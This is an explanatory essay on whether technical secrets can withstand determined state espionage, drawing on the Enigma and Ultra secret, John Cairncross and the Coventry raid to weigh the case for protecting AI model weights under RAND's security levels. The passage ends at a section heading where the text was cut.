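# Technical secrets that withstood determined state espionage, and what they imply for AI model weights

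## The claim that no secret survives, and how to test it

Technical espionage is a state's effort to obtain designs, methods or scientific results that another state, or a company based there, wants to keep secret. It has often succeeded, and some people conclude that a state that wants a secret badly enough will get it. In recent years this claim has come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where the secret is a file of numbers called the model weights. The weights hold the abilities a model acquired in training, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model.

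Some past secrets may be counterexamples. British codebreakers read German Enigma messages during the Second World War. The United States photographed the Soviet Union from its Corona satellites, and later built aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Government cryptographers worked out methods years before academics did. Whether these secrets held, against whom and for how long, bears on whether a company or a government could keep the weights of a powerful model secret.

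### The strong claim and the weak claim

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses the half-joking name "security doomers" for people who think either that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by sophisticated states, or that protection would slow research too much to be worth the effort. These two claims need separate treatment because different evidence counts against each.

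The strong claim is that any state that tries hard enough gets any secret it wants. Brundage rejects it but describes its appeal fairly. An attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. An attacker's resources can also be enormous. Stuxnet, the computer attack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and it worked even though Iran took the plant's security very seriously. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. An AI company also has to trust its employees, some of whom may be spies or may be coerced.

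Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expressed the worry earlier in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. He argued that American investment in AI would count for nothing if China could copy the finished weights. The essay includes a remark by the investor Marc Andreessen, whose stated assumption was that China was already downloading all the American laboratories' research and code every night. It also reports an unnamed security expert's estimate that, even after a crash programme of private defence, China would probably still get the weights of a human-level AI if it made them its first priority.

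That estimate is narrower than the claim that no secret survives. The same expert thought that something close to a government project could cut the chance of theft to single digits, so the estimate applies to companies that defend themselves alone. Aschenbrenner warned against fatalism and wanted much heavier security.

The weak claim is that defence may be possible but isn't worth the sacrifice, which is mostly speed. If fewer employees have access to the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and if a company divides up knowledge of its methods, fewer people look at each problem. Brundage notes that a measure would be untenable if it halved a company's pace or annoyed its researchers into joining a competitor. Requiring security clearances for all staff would shut out the many non-citizens American AI companies depend on.

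Market incentives make this worse. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a theft or a hidden backdoor could do to its country, and that it loses ground if it pays for security and its competitors do not. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, likewise calls for public investment in measures that single companies cannot justify commercially.

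Aschenbrenner answers the weak claim by treating it as a collective action problem. A slowdown of 10 per cent may put one laboratory at a disadvantage, but if all of them accept it, the country advances at 90 per cent of full speed and keeps a lead it would otherwise lose. This argument is persuasive only if unprotected secrets leak more or less completely and adequate protection slows work by something like 10 per cent. Neither assumption is based on measurement. The weak claim is therefore harder to refute than the strong one, and a historical secret bears on it only if the record shows both whether secrecy worked and how much it hindered the owner.

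### Model weights and RAND's five levels

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them over enormous quantities of data until the model performs well. RAND, an American policy research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would prefer the weights to anything else an AI company owns. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever copies the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might infer it from the weights. Running the model is cheap by comparison, and RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such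 models process. The thief can also run it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

A trillion weights at two bytes each fill a two-terabyte file, which is large by everyday standards but small for a data centre, and fits on a portable drive. Copying such a file out of the place where its owner keeps it is usually called exfiltration.

Most of what spies have stolen takes further resources to use. A blueprint, for example, is of little use without a factory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that a stolen AI training method likewise helps only an actor with the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas stolen weights give a capability that works at once. Techniques are harder to guard than weights, though, because a researcher can pass one on in a short conversation.

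RAND's report sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defines a Security Level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
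| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders, people with authorised access who pass a secret on, are hard to place in this scheme because they have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already have access. RAND puts them at SL3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate. Attackers at the two upper levels also have resources that only a state can supply, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

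The definitions are worded more cautiously at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces, so even the highest level offers no guarantee. The strong claim amounts to saying that nobody can build an SL5 system. RAND interviewed 32 experts, whose opinions on the upper levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement suggests that the question remains open.

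No one could settle the question by inspecting a working example of SL5. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and Nevo, who led that report, later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from an industry task force, aims to make the level available as an option by 2028 or 2029. Its design would restrict how developers work. The protected network would have no connection to the outside world, each set of machines with direct access to the weights would stay within one facility, and large transfers between facilities would travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this last rule might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

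### What one counterexample proves

The strong claim covers every secret and every determined state, so one genuine exception refutes it. A genuine exception must be a case in which a capable state made a serious effort to get the secret for as long as it mattered, and failed.

When a secret survives, a defender of the claim can always reply that the state did not try hard enough. If every failure counts as proof of insufficient effort, no evidence could count against the claim. To test the claim, we have to set the standard of effort before looking at the outcome. RAND's top class can serve as that standard. Its dollar figures and hacking skills do not apply to the 1940s, but its priority level does, so a reasonable test is whether the secret was among the few things that an adversary's intelligence services most wanted.

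One surviving secret would refute the claim that no secret survives, but it would be weak evidence about how often secrets survive. Suppose that determined states obtain 95 per cent of the secrets they go after, and that history contains fifty such contests, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one secret survives is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Someone deciding whether to build a dangerous model on the assumption that its weights won't be stolen needs to know how likely survival is.

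RAND estimates how feasible each method of attack is in a single operation, and cautions that the chance of a breach rises when many attempts are likely. If each of a hundred independent attempts had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent. The top states can each mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind that SL4 addresses, though they spread them over many targets.

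Counting cases also cannot give a reliable success rate. In 2019 participants in an online discussion of AI risk asked whether governments or companies had done better at keeping powerful technological secrets. They thought of nuclear weapons immediately but came up with few other examples. Such a short list omits secrets that still hold, which makes secrecy look weaker than it is, and thefts that nobody has noticed, which makes it look stronger. A small and skewed set of cases can still show which circumstances went with survival, if someone asks the same questions about each case.

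### Five questions for each case

We can test the claim that no secret survives mainly by asking five questions about each case. Who was the adversary? Was it trying to get the secret? Was the secret's existence at stake, or its content? How long did secrecy have to last? What evidence shows that it held?

Keeping a secret from newspapers or a minor power is little evidence that it could be kept from the world's best intelligence services. The adversary's reach matters as well as its skill. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working covertly from a distance, and warns that a company will find its weights much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. A historical secret was easier to protect if it was held behind a guarded border and everyone who knew it was under the owner's jurisdiction, and any comparison should note that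 advantage.

A state's ability to steal a secret doesn't show that it tried. Even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations, so most secrets never face one. Aschenbrenner's hope in 2024 rested partly on the judgement that the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped how much advanced AI would matter, and that American security needed only to stay ahead of an effort that was still growing. Thiergart and colleagues expect strong incentives for theft once models can automate AI research. A secret that survived because no capable state wanted it is therefore a poor guide to whether model weights will stay secret.

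An adversary often does not try to steal a secret because it does not know the secret exists. The existence of a capability therefore has to be distinguished from its content, the details a rival needs to copy or defeat it. In codebreaking, nearly all the value can lie in keeping the capability's existence secret, because an enemy who learns that its cipher has been broken can change it without knowing how it was broken. A weapon's existence, by contrast, may be public while its workings stay secret.

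AI companies advertise their models and sell access to them, so adversaries know that most weights exist, and only the content is secret. Historical cases in which the adversary suspected nothing are therefore a poor guide to most weights. A model that a company keeps for its own research is a partial exception, though it may not stay hidden for long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define observability as the extent to which outsiders can detect or infer a technique from a system's behaviour and other external signals. The concept also applies to a whole model.

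Some secrets have to last for one campaign, others for a generation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe AI techniques as having a shelf life, which ends when something better comes along or another party makes the same discovery independently. Shelf lives range from weeks to years. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition, which would make the commercial life of a set of weights short. Secrecy has to last longer when it is meant to prevent harm. Weights that could help someone build a biological weapon remain dangerous after better models appear, at least until defences catch up.

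The evidence that a secret held is usually the weakest part of the account, because owners don't notice a skilled theft. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks. An owner's confidence is therefore weak evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from an adversary that kept relying on a broken cipher, spent years on a design that the secret would have ruled out, or left archives showing that its analysts guessed wrong.

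## How Britain kept the breaking of Enigma secret

The German armed forces used the Enigma cipher machine to encrypt much of their radio traffic in the Second World War. When an operator typed a letter, current ran through a plugboard and a row of wheels and lit a lamp under a substitute letter. The wheels turned as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing. The receiver needed a machine with the same settings, which both operators took from a key that usually changed daily. The machine itself was not secret. Its manufacturer, Arthur Scherbius, advertised it in the 1920s, and the German navy adopted a modified version in 1926, as the historian Rebecca Ratcliff recounts in *Delusions of Intelligence*.

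Polish codebreakers were the first to solve the German army's version of Enigma. In 1932 their cipher bureau put three young mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki, on the problem. French intelligence gave them documents it had bought from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in a German army cipher unit. Each German operator chose a starting position for the wheels and enciphered it twice at the head of the message, and the Poles exploited this weakness by comparing the two encipherments of the same letters. In July 1939, with invasion imminent, they gave Britain and France replicas of the machine and an account of their methods.

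The British codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, north-west of London. The codeword Ultra began as a security classification above Top Secret, as Campbell explains in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, and later came to mean the intelligence itself. It covered Enigma and other systems, including Tunny, a teleprinter cipher that senior German commanders used. Louis Tordella, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), defined Ultra as the agreed British and American word for decrypts of any high-level system that the two countries attacked. His definition comes from *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a book review that the CIA kept secret until 1996.

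Britain had to hide both its success in breaking Enigma and its method, because Germany could have cut off the intelligence if it had understood the problem. After the war Otto Buggisch, a German army cryptanalyst, listed five weaknesses in Enigma for his interrogators, including that two of its wheels moved too rarely. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, quote the Allied verdict that fixing any one of the five could easily have put the machine beyond the codebreakers' reach.

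### Who knew, and how much

The Poles had kept their success to a small team and told no ally for years. Britain could not limit the secret to so few people, because it was reading Enigma on a large scale. By 1944, according to Tordella, the British had almost 200 bombes, the machines that searched for each day's settings, and the Americans had more than 100. In *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal study that the NSA declassified in 2007, Joseph Meyer writes that thousands of people in Britain, the United States and the war theatres knew that the Allies were reading high-level German signals. He repeats a story, which he calls apocryphal, that Washington cab drivers knew where the codebreaking centres were. He adds that, with 13,000 people working in two such centres, it would be surprising if the Germans had known nothing.

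But only a handful of cryptanalysts and intelligence analysts knew enough to tell an enemy which radio links and keys the Allies were reading, how they did it, how quickly, and what the messages contained.

The mathematician Gordon Welchman ran into this compartmentation as soon as he arrived at Bletchley Park in September 1939. In *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* (1986), he recalls that his superior, Dilly Knox, told him nothing about how the Poles had obtained their results. Welchman also did not hear that colleagues were planning the bombe and making the perforated sheets on which the main Polish method depended. Knox soon sent him to another building to study call signs, where he reinvented the sheets by himself and only then learned that they already existed. He did not appreciate how much Bletchley Park owed to Rejewski until more than forty years later.

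This is a small example of how secrecy wastes effort, since a scarce mathematician spent his time on a problem that had already been solved. Bletchley Park limited the waste by relaxing the rule where the work required it. Welchman saw that reading Enigma on a large scale would require interception, codebreaking and intelligence analysis to work closely together, and his superiors agreed to centralise their coordination. When the codebreakers needed better cooperation from the intercept station at Chatham, they told its commander the secret and showed him how they broke a key.

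Commanders in the field were a greater danger because their actions could reveal the secret. Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer, ran the distribution of Ultra to Churchill and to military commands around the world. He set up Special Liaison Units, small groups of trained officers who took decrypts to the commanders and guided their use. Tordella thought little of Winterbotham's book but gave him full credit for this system, and called its measures extreme, necessary and successful. American officers copied the system after visiting Bletchley Park.

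The British also disguised the source of the decrypts. Ratcliff describes how they often attributed the intelligence to "Boniface", an invented agent in the German command, and let commanders act on it only when a second source could explain the knowledge. But commanders distrusted reports from agents. Meyer found that the Allies had to tell many of them that the information came from Enigma before they would rely on it, so more people learned the secret.

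Law and loyalty kept people quiet. Recruits swore an oath of lifelong secrecy, and the Official Secrets Act made disclosure a crime. The Allies also explained to those who knew the secret why it mattered and how much damage a lapse could do. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, counts this frankness among the protections. The German navy's codebreakers printed similar warnings on their reports, but endangered security by sending the reports to too many area commanders, attachés and naval missions, according to navyhistory.au.

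### What the Germans found out

Germany received its first evidence that Enigma had been broken within weeks of invading Poland. Its forces captured Polish papers containing decrypts of German messages, and others showing that two mathematics students from Poznań had drawn exceptionally large salaries. Captured members of the Polish organisation told interrogators that they had broken Enigma, but the interrogators never learned how. German cryptologists then re-examined the machine and correctly identified the double encipherment as a weakness. They reasoned that exploiting it would take either a special deciphering machine or a lengthy operation with punch-card equipment, and doubted that the Poles had managed either. The Poles had in fact built a deciphering machine, the bomba.

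This inquiry cleared Enigma, but the precautions that followed nearly ended the Allied success. The Germans dropped the double encipherment and raised the number of plugboard connections from six pairs to ten. Meyer's German witnesses dated the new procedure to early 1940. Welchman, who dates it to May, writes that it completely defeated the perforated sheets. Until the first bombes arrived months later, Bletchley Park depended on careless German operators who chose predictable settings. After France fell, German investigators searched French files for signs that Enigma was insecure and found none, partly because the French had destroyed or moved their papers.

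In May 1941 the German navy lost the battleship *Bismarck*, which the Germans blamed on loose talk and secret agents. Times Higher Education credits Ultra with helping to sink the ship, but Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, credits direction finding and the analysis of traffic patterns. The navy reviewed its ciphers that October, and a bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at Exeter gives the outcome as "Concluded: no problems." Even so, in February 1942 the navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until December.

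After the Allied landings in North Africa in late 1942, General Martini, the German air force's chief signals officer, judged Enigma only partly secure and banned operational orders by radio. In the navy, Admiral Dönitz was uneasy too. An unsigned account on the site Weapons and Warfare quotes his log for April 1943, when his codebreakers decrypted an Allied report on U-boat positions. He found it disquieting that the Allies suspected submarines in an area where none had used its radio for several days.

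The most direct warning came that August. German naval staff noticed that between 3 and 11 August Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat meeting point at sea. On 10 August a message arrived through Switzerland from the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. It reported that the Americans had been deciphering the orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. The source was a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014), a post on the blog Chris Intel Corner, reproduces the message but leaves open whether this person was a German agent or had talked to Swiss officials who passed the news on. According to Meyer, the Abwehr considered the source its best in Washington.

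The navy's security staff replied that continuous reading was out of the question. They accepted only that the Allies might have taken key lists from a sunken U-boat, and ordered an emergency change under the keyword "Andromeda". In such a change, each crew opened a sealed envelope containing a codeword and added the values of its letters to the settings in the printed key. This gave little protection if the Allies had the printed key. According to an Allied history of the work on naval Enigma, someone who already held it had 8 wheel orders and 26 sets of plug connections to try, or 208 combinations. A completely unknown key had 336 wheel orders and about 140 million million sets of plug connections.

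Army investigators meanwhile looked again at whether Poland had broken Enigma. In 1943 or 1944 two Polish officers in a prison camp in Hamburg told them that Poland had read Enigma for several years before the war. Both had held senior posts in the Warsaw bureau but could not explain the method, and the German who questioned them did not press for it. One German witness later claimed that the officers had refused to talk. The investigators concluded that the Poles had once read some traffic and that Enigma was now safe. They did not follow up a statement by an Allied prisoner in North Africa, who had described a very large British and American "park" of punch-card machines. Meyer suspects that "park" was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park.

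In March 1944 Allied forces sank a submarine and a tanker at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean. The German navy responded with separate settings for individual U-boats. In July it assigned Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein, who knew nothing about Enigma, to test the machine's security with two officers and ten men. Within six months Frowein worked out how to break the naval version from 25 letters of guessed text, according to Weierud and Zabell (50 according to Meyer). He won a medal, and the navy ordered new wheels for the machine, but the order came too late to make a difference.

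Information that the Allies were reading Enigma reached German officials several times, and each time they explained it away. In *Search for Security*, a study of the surviving naval inquiries, Ratcliff attributes this to flawed methods and a refusal to take fairly obvious signs seriously. The investigators blamed Allied agents and, above all, radar and other location equipment, in which they assumed the Allies were ahead.

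Germany's compartmentation made these errors more likely and so helped to protect the British secret. Germany had six main codebreaking services that seldom cooperated, and the army did not let its cryptologists study its real messages. They judged how secure Enigma would be if its operators were careful. The armed forces high command never learned of the warning from Washington, because a 1940 order by Hitler kept information from people who did not need it. The high command's leading cryptologist never saw the captured Polish decrypts, because an army officer who disliked him kept them.

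Ratcliff stresses the Germans' faith in Enigma, while Meyer thinks that from 1943 they acted as if they knew of a large mechanised effort to break it. They moved traffic to cables, used couriers to deliver the orders for the Ardennes offensive of 1944, and split their communications among more and more keys, all of which made the codebreakers' work harder. These views differ less than they appear to, because German officers increasingly believed that the Allies were reading some Enigma messages but attributed this to stolen keys or traitors. A better wheel that might have shut the codebreakers out was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off ordering it because they still considered Enigma secure.

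Meyer argues that the Polish affair does not support the usual view that a codebreaking success is lost once the enemy hears of it. The Germans heard from captured documents, prisoners and a spy that Enigma had been broken, but they did not believe it because nobody showed them how the attack worked. Compartmentation was crucial because the people who talked did not know the method. Luck also played a part, since Meyer thinks a few more interrogations could have changed the outcome.

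The German inquiries examined Germany's own cipher and questioned whoever happened to fall into German hands. They were not a sustained attempt to place an agent inside Bletchley Park, so the case is weak evidence of how well Britain could have resisted such an attempt by Germany, and the Soviet Union did have a spy there.

### John Cairncross and the Soviet Union

John Cairncross, a British civil servant, became secretary in 1940 to Lord Hankey, the minister responsible for the intelligence services. Later, when the army was about to call him up, he used his knowledge of languages to arrange a transfer to Bletchley Park, according to a historical note from the U.S. Department of Defense (2015). He passed Tunny decrypts to Moscow while he worked there.

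Cairncross wrote in his autobiography that he had tried to stop spying because he could not believe that Britain would deliberately withhold such information from an ally. He started again when he found that it did, according to EBSCO's *John Cairncross*. KGB records list 5,832 documents from him between 1941 and 1945, according to Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*, although Moscow distrusted most of this material until 1943.

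Moscow had the decrypts, but how much they helped is uncertain. The Department of Defense note says they most likely enabled the Soviet army to prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in 1943. A book based on KGB files, which Spartacus Educational quotes, instead emphasises decrypts of German air force messages and credits them with a crucial part in Soviet raids that destroyed more than 500 aircraft. The article *John Cairncross* on Kris Yotam's wiki says only that the Tunny material may have influenced the battle.

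The theft also undermines Meyer's conclusion that the codebreaking organisations themselves were secure. Fewer than 1,000 people worked on Tunny, 600 of them intercept operators, and he estimated that fewer than 100 knew what the decrypts contained. Because the Germans never lost confidence in Tunny, Meyer inferred that the success had not leaked, that these organisations were secure, and that the leaks about Enigma must have come from outside the well-informed circle. But he was judging only by German behaviour, and the Tunny secret had leaked from inside Bletchley Park to a state that had no reason to tell Germany.

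Cairncross may not have been Moscow's only source. Meyer notes that in 1942 the Russians asked the British for details of Ultra's success, so they apparently knew of it already. Kahn claimed in a 1967 book that Soviet codebreakers had solved Enigma messages themselves by 1942. The Soviet Union also had agents elsewhere in the British government.

None of this alerted Germany, because the Soviet Union was fighting Germany too and gained from the decrypts. If Cairncross had worked for a country friendly to Germany, the same breach could have ended Ultra. He confessed in 1964 to MI5, the British security service, which kept his confession secret.

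### The silence until 1974

The Allies kept the secret from the Germans after defeating them. When they questioned German cryptologists in 1945, they did not mention their own successes. One prisoner, Dr Fricke, asked whether they had solved a certain type of German hand cipher, and his interrogators said they could not answer. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still wrote that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. He relied partly on conversations with former Allied specialists who, he wrote, had confirmed that the naval version was secure. He also could not believe that the victors would have kept quiet about such a triumph.

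By then, books had already disclosed that Enigma had been broken. In 1967 a Polish book described the young codebreakers' work, but former German officers dismissed it as wishful thinking. In 1972 Sir John Masterman described how Britain had run its double agents, publishing in the United States to get round the Official Secrets Act. He did not mention Ultra, but Campbell points out that a careful reader could have inferred that Britain had an excellent way to check what German intelligence believed. *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* notes that the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge disclosed in his memoirs in 1973 that Britain had broken Enigma. In the same year Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had supplied Schmidt's documents to the Poles, published a book on the subject. No important periodical reviewed it, and it sold badly.

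In 1974 Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*, breaking the oath he had administered to recruits. The news spread around the world, and the British government finally admitted the wartime success. Deutsch suggests that readers had ignored earlier accounts because writers often mixed the claim about Enigma with sensational stories of doubtful authority, and because few people in Britain or America paid attention to books in other languages. Most of Britain's official war historians had never learned about Ultra, so their volumes contained nothing to support the rumours.

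Britain's thirty years of silence kept the secret from the public, most historians, the Germans and perhaps the governments of smaller countries. But the Soviet Union, a determined state and Britain's main adversary for most of that time, had already received the decrypts during the war.

Writers explain the delay in several ways. Tordella's review shows that intelligence officials in 1974 still thought disclosure would do harm. He feared that foreign governments would learn how capable British and American codebreakers had been in the 1940s, consider what modern computers added, and replace ciphers he called lucrative targets. A second possible reason is that Britain's own machine, Typex, was a modified version of the commercial Enigma. The blog post *German Cryptanalytic Attacks on the British World War II "TYPEX" Machine* (2018) hints that this similarity may explain why a document on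 German attacks against Typex remained classified until 2018. Habit alone may also explain the delay, since Britain never produced an official history of its intelligence work in the First World War and did not admit until 1980 that its foreign intelligence service existed in peacetime.

The best-known explanation for Britain's silence is an unsourced account that it sold captured Enigma machines to other countries and then read their messages. Kahn put it forward in his December 1974 review of Winterbotham's book, introducing it with the words "It seems". He wrote that Britain had gathered up as many of the machines as it could find and later sold them to emerging nations, which had only recently changed to new systems. He named no buyer and no message that Britain had read this way. The account is plausible, because German manufacturers had produced more than 30,000 Enigmas and buyers would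 have had no reason to distrust them while the wartime success remained secret. It also fits Tordella's worry about current targets, although he does not mention any sales. Without records of a sale or decrypts from a buyer, Kahn's account is a guess about why Britain kept quiet.

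## Acting on a secret without revealing it, in wartime and in AI services

Ultra helped the Allies only when it changed what commanders did, and each change could make the Germans wonder how the Allies had known. The risk grew with repeated use, because one well-aimed attack might look like luck but a long run of them would look suspicious.

Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. According to his *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), Allied attacks guided by decrypts sank 45 per cent of the Axis cargo shipped to North Africa in October 1942. The Germans could respond to such losses without understanding their cause. By the end of 1941, earlier sinkings had led them to send more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean, which neutralised the British base at Malta and for a time cancelled out the value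 of the shipping decrypts.

Steering convoys away from U-boats left less evidence of codebreaking than attacking the U-boats did. In the second half of 1941 the Admiralty used decrypts to route Atlantic convoys around them, and Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. A U-boat captain who met no convoy learned little, because in such a large ocean he often met none anyway.

### Coventry, November 1940

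On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers attacked Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands, and killed 507 civilians. The best-known story about protecting Ultra is that Churchill let this happen. It comes from *The Ultra Secret*, in which Winterbotham wrote that a decrypt spelling out the name Coventry arrived at 3 p.m. that day, and that he telephoned the news to one of Churchill's private secretaries. Churchill then supposedly had to choose between evacuating the city, which might expose the source, and leaving its people to be bombed.

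McIver (2002) points out in *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* that other writers told the story differently. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had two days' warning. William Stevenson wrote that the spymaster William Stephenson advised Churchill to let the city burn. All three versions contradict one another and the surviving records.

An Air Staff note in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940* records the first warnings. On 11 November the staff heard that a German prisoner had told his room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, due between 15 and 20 November. On the same day "another source" revealed German plans for a gigantic raid under the code name Moonlight Sonata. The writer used the phrase "another source" to disguise an Enigma decrypt, even in a secret internal paper.

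The decrypt referred to four numbered target areas without naming them. British analysts had a captured German map on which the numbers 1 to 4 marked areas in southern England, so they expected an attack on or near London. The numbers actually stood for parts of Coventry, according to *Conclusions*, the last part of a reconstruction on the Ghost Bombers website. Early on 12 November, another decrypt gave settings for the radio beams that guided German bombers. The Air Ministry scientist R. V. Jones worked out that the beams pointed to Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry, but nothing in the message connected them with Moonlight Sonata.

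Then the codebreakers lost access to the German air force keys they needed. They issued no Ultra report between 1.15 a.m. on 13 November and 2.40 a.m. on 15 November, according to *Wednesday 13 November*, an earlier part of the same reconstruction. This gap rules out the decrypt that Winterbotham remembered. Jones, who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham, also denied that any such message existed.

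According to Churchill's official biographer, Martin Gilbert (2008), the prime minister read a summary shortly after midday on 14 November that put the target "probably in the vicinity of London". That afternoon he set off for the country, but after reading the latest intelligence in his car he told the driver to turn back, because he did not want to sleep peacefully while the capital was under attack. He sent two private secretaries to a shelter and the typists home, then went up to the Air Ministry roof to wait for the bombers, which did not come.

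The target became clear only when the Germans switched on their beams. By about 3 p.m. British radio monitors had established that the beams crossed over Coventry. Winterbotham gave the same hour for his decrypt, so after more than thirty years he may have misremembered the beam finding as a decrypt. At 4.15 p.m. the Air Ministry put its counter-plan, Cold Water, into effect. The plan called for jamming the beams, attacking the bombers' airfields and the transmitters near Cherbourg, and concentrating night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raiders. Gilbert adds that it brought in fire engines and rescue workers from surrounding towns.

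These measures did little good. An official despatch in The Gazette records 123 fighter sorties in defence of the city and no conclusive combat. But a government hiding its foreknowledge would hardly have ordered such a response. McIver also lists four historians who had rejected the story, the earliest by 1979.

A fairer criticism is that British intelligence failed to identify the target. The first decrypt contained the word KORN, the German code name for Coventry. *Conclusions* argues that its meaning would not have been hard to guess, since the Germans often chose thinly disguised code names and few German nouns begin with "Co". Nobody is known to have worked it out before the raid. Jones had not seen the report on the prisoner. Two days after the raid, an officer at Bletchley Park complained that his team was not receiving the air force's data on the beams, which would have helped it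 break the key. Secrecy was only part of the reason, because an air force signals officer apparently feared that outside information would "contaminate" the decrypts.

Winterbotham also overstated the dilemma. Even if a decrypt had named Coventry, the British could have attributed a warning to the prisoner or the beams, and the Germans would have had no particular reason to suspect that Enigma was broken.

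### Giving the enemy another explanation

In the Mediterranean, when a decrypt gave the position of a convoy, the British usually sent an aircraft to fly over it openly before they attacked, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. *Enigma · Volume 12*, an anonymous online history, calls this the classic device. If aircraft had appeared over every convoy and nowhere else, the flights themselves would have looked suspicious, so some had to search empty sea.

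Invented agents served a similar purpose. One of them, Boniface, was meant to mislead Britain's own officers, but an often repeated and poorly supported story describes a trick aimed at the Germans. After sinking a convoy without time to arrange a reconnaissance flight, the British supposedly radioed congratulations to a nonexistent agent in Naples, in a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

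A better documented deception involved a German spy whom MI5 controlled under the name Tate. When a U-boat sank and the Germans did not know why, Tate told them that a drunken British naval officer had boasted of sinking it with a new minefield, which did not exist. According to an account from the NSA, an order decrypted a few days later closed the area to U-boats. The British could therefore check whether the enemy had believed a false explanation, which few owners of a secret can do.

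American and British forces in North Africa wrote rules for disguising what they learned from intercepting radio messages in the field. Most of these messages were in simpler codes than Enigma, and the Germans knew that the Allies were listening. *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources*, which Allied Force Headquarters (1943) issued on General Eisenhower's authority, distinguishes this general knowledge from knowledge of particular results. An enemy who only suspects interception may do nothing, but if he learns that the Allies knew the exact location of one of his regiments on a certain night, he will change the code that gave it away and probably every similar code.

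The memorandum bans phrases such as "reliable source", because the Germans had worked out what they meant. It gives examples of better disguises. If an intercept revealed that the enemy had postponed an attack by two hours, headquarters was to tell the troops that air reconnaissance had seen a large concentration and that they should prepare for an attack within three hours. If an intercept revealed that an enemy unit would withdraw at dusk, headquarters was to order the troops to keep in close contact with it and attack if it showed signs of leaving. The troops received an instruction they could use, but it was less precise than the intercept, and they could not judge how reliable it was.

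The Admiralty sometimes left targets alone to avoid revealing that it could read German signals. After the *Bismarck* sank in 1941, decrypts revealed the positions of German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty left two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, off its list of targets so that the losses would not look suspiciously complete. British warships then came across both by chance, and the Germans lost them anyway. In 1943 the Admiralty was reluctant to attack the meeting points where U-boats refuelled, because the Allies knew of them mainly from decrypts. The US Navy thought the gain worth the risk and attacked. These attacks caused the pattern that alarmed German naval staff that August.

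Historians disagree about how much these precautions achieved. The essay *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* follows Ratcliff and argues that Allied operations were rather obvious, so German overconfidence protected the secret more than cover did. Hinsley gives the precautions more credit. In a second lecture, Hinsley (1993) said that any confirmation of their suspicions would have led the Germans to make changes that were difficult but possible. Both explanations can be right, because how much observers change their minds depends on both the evidence and their prior beliefs.

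### How suspicion adds up

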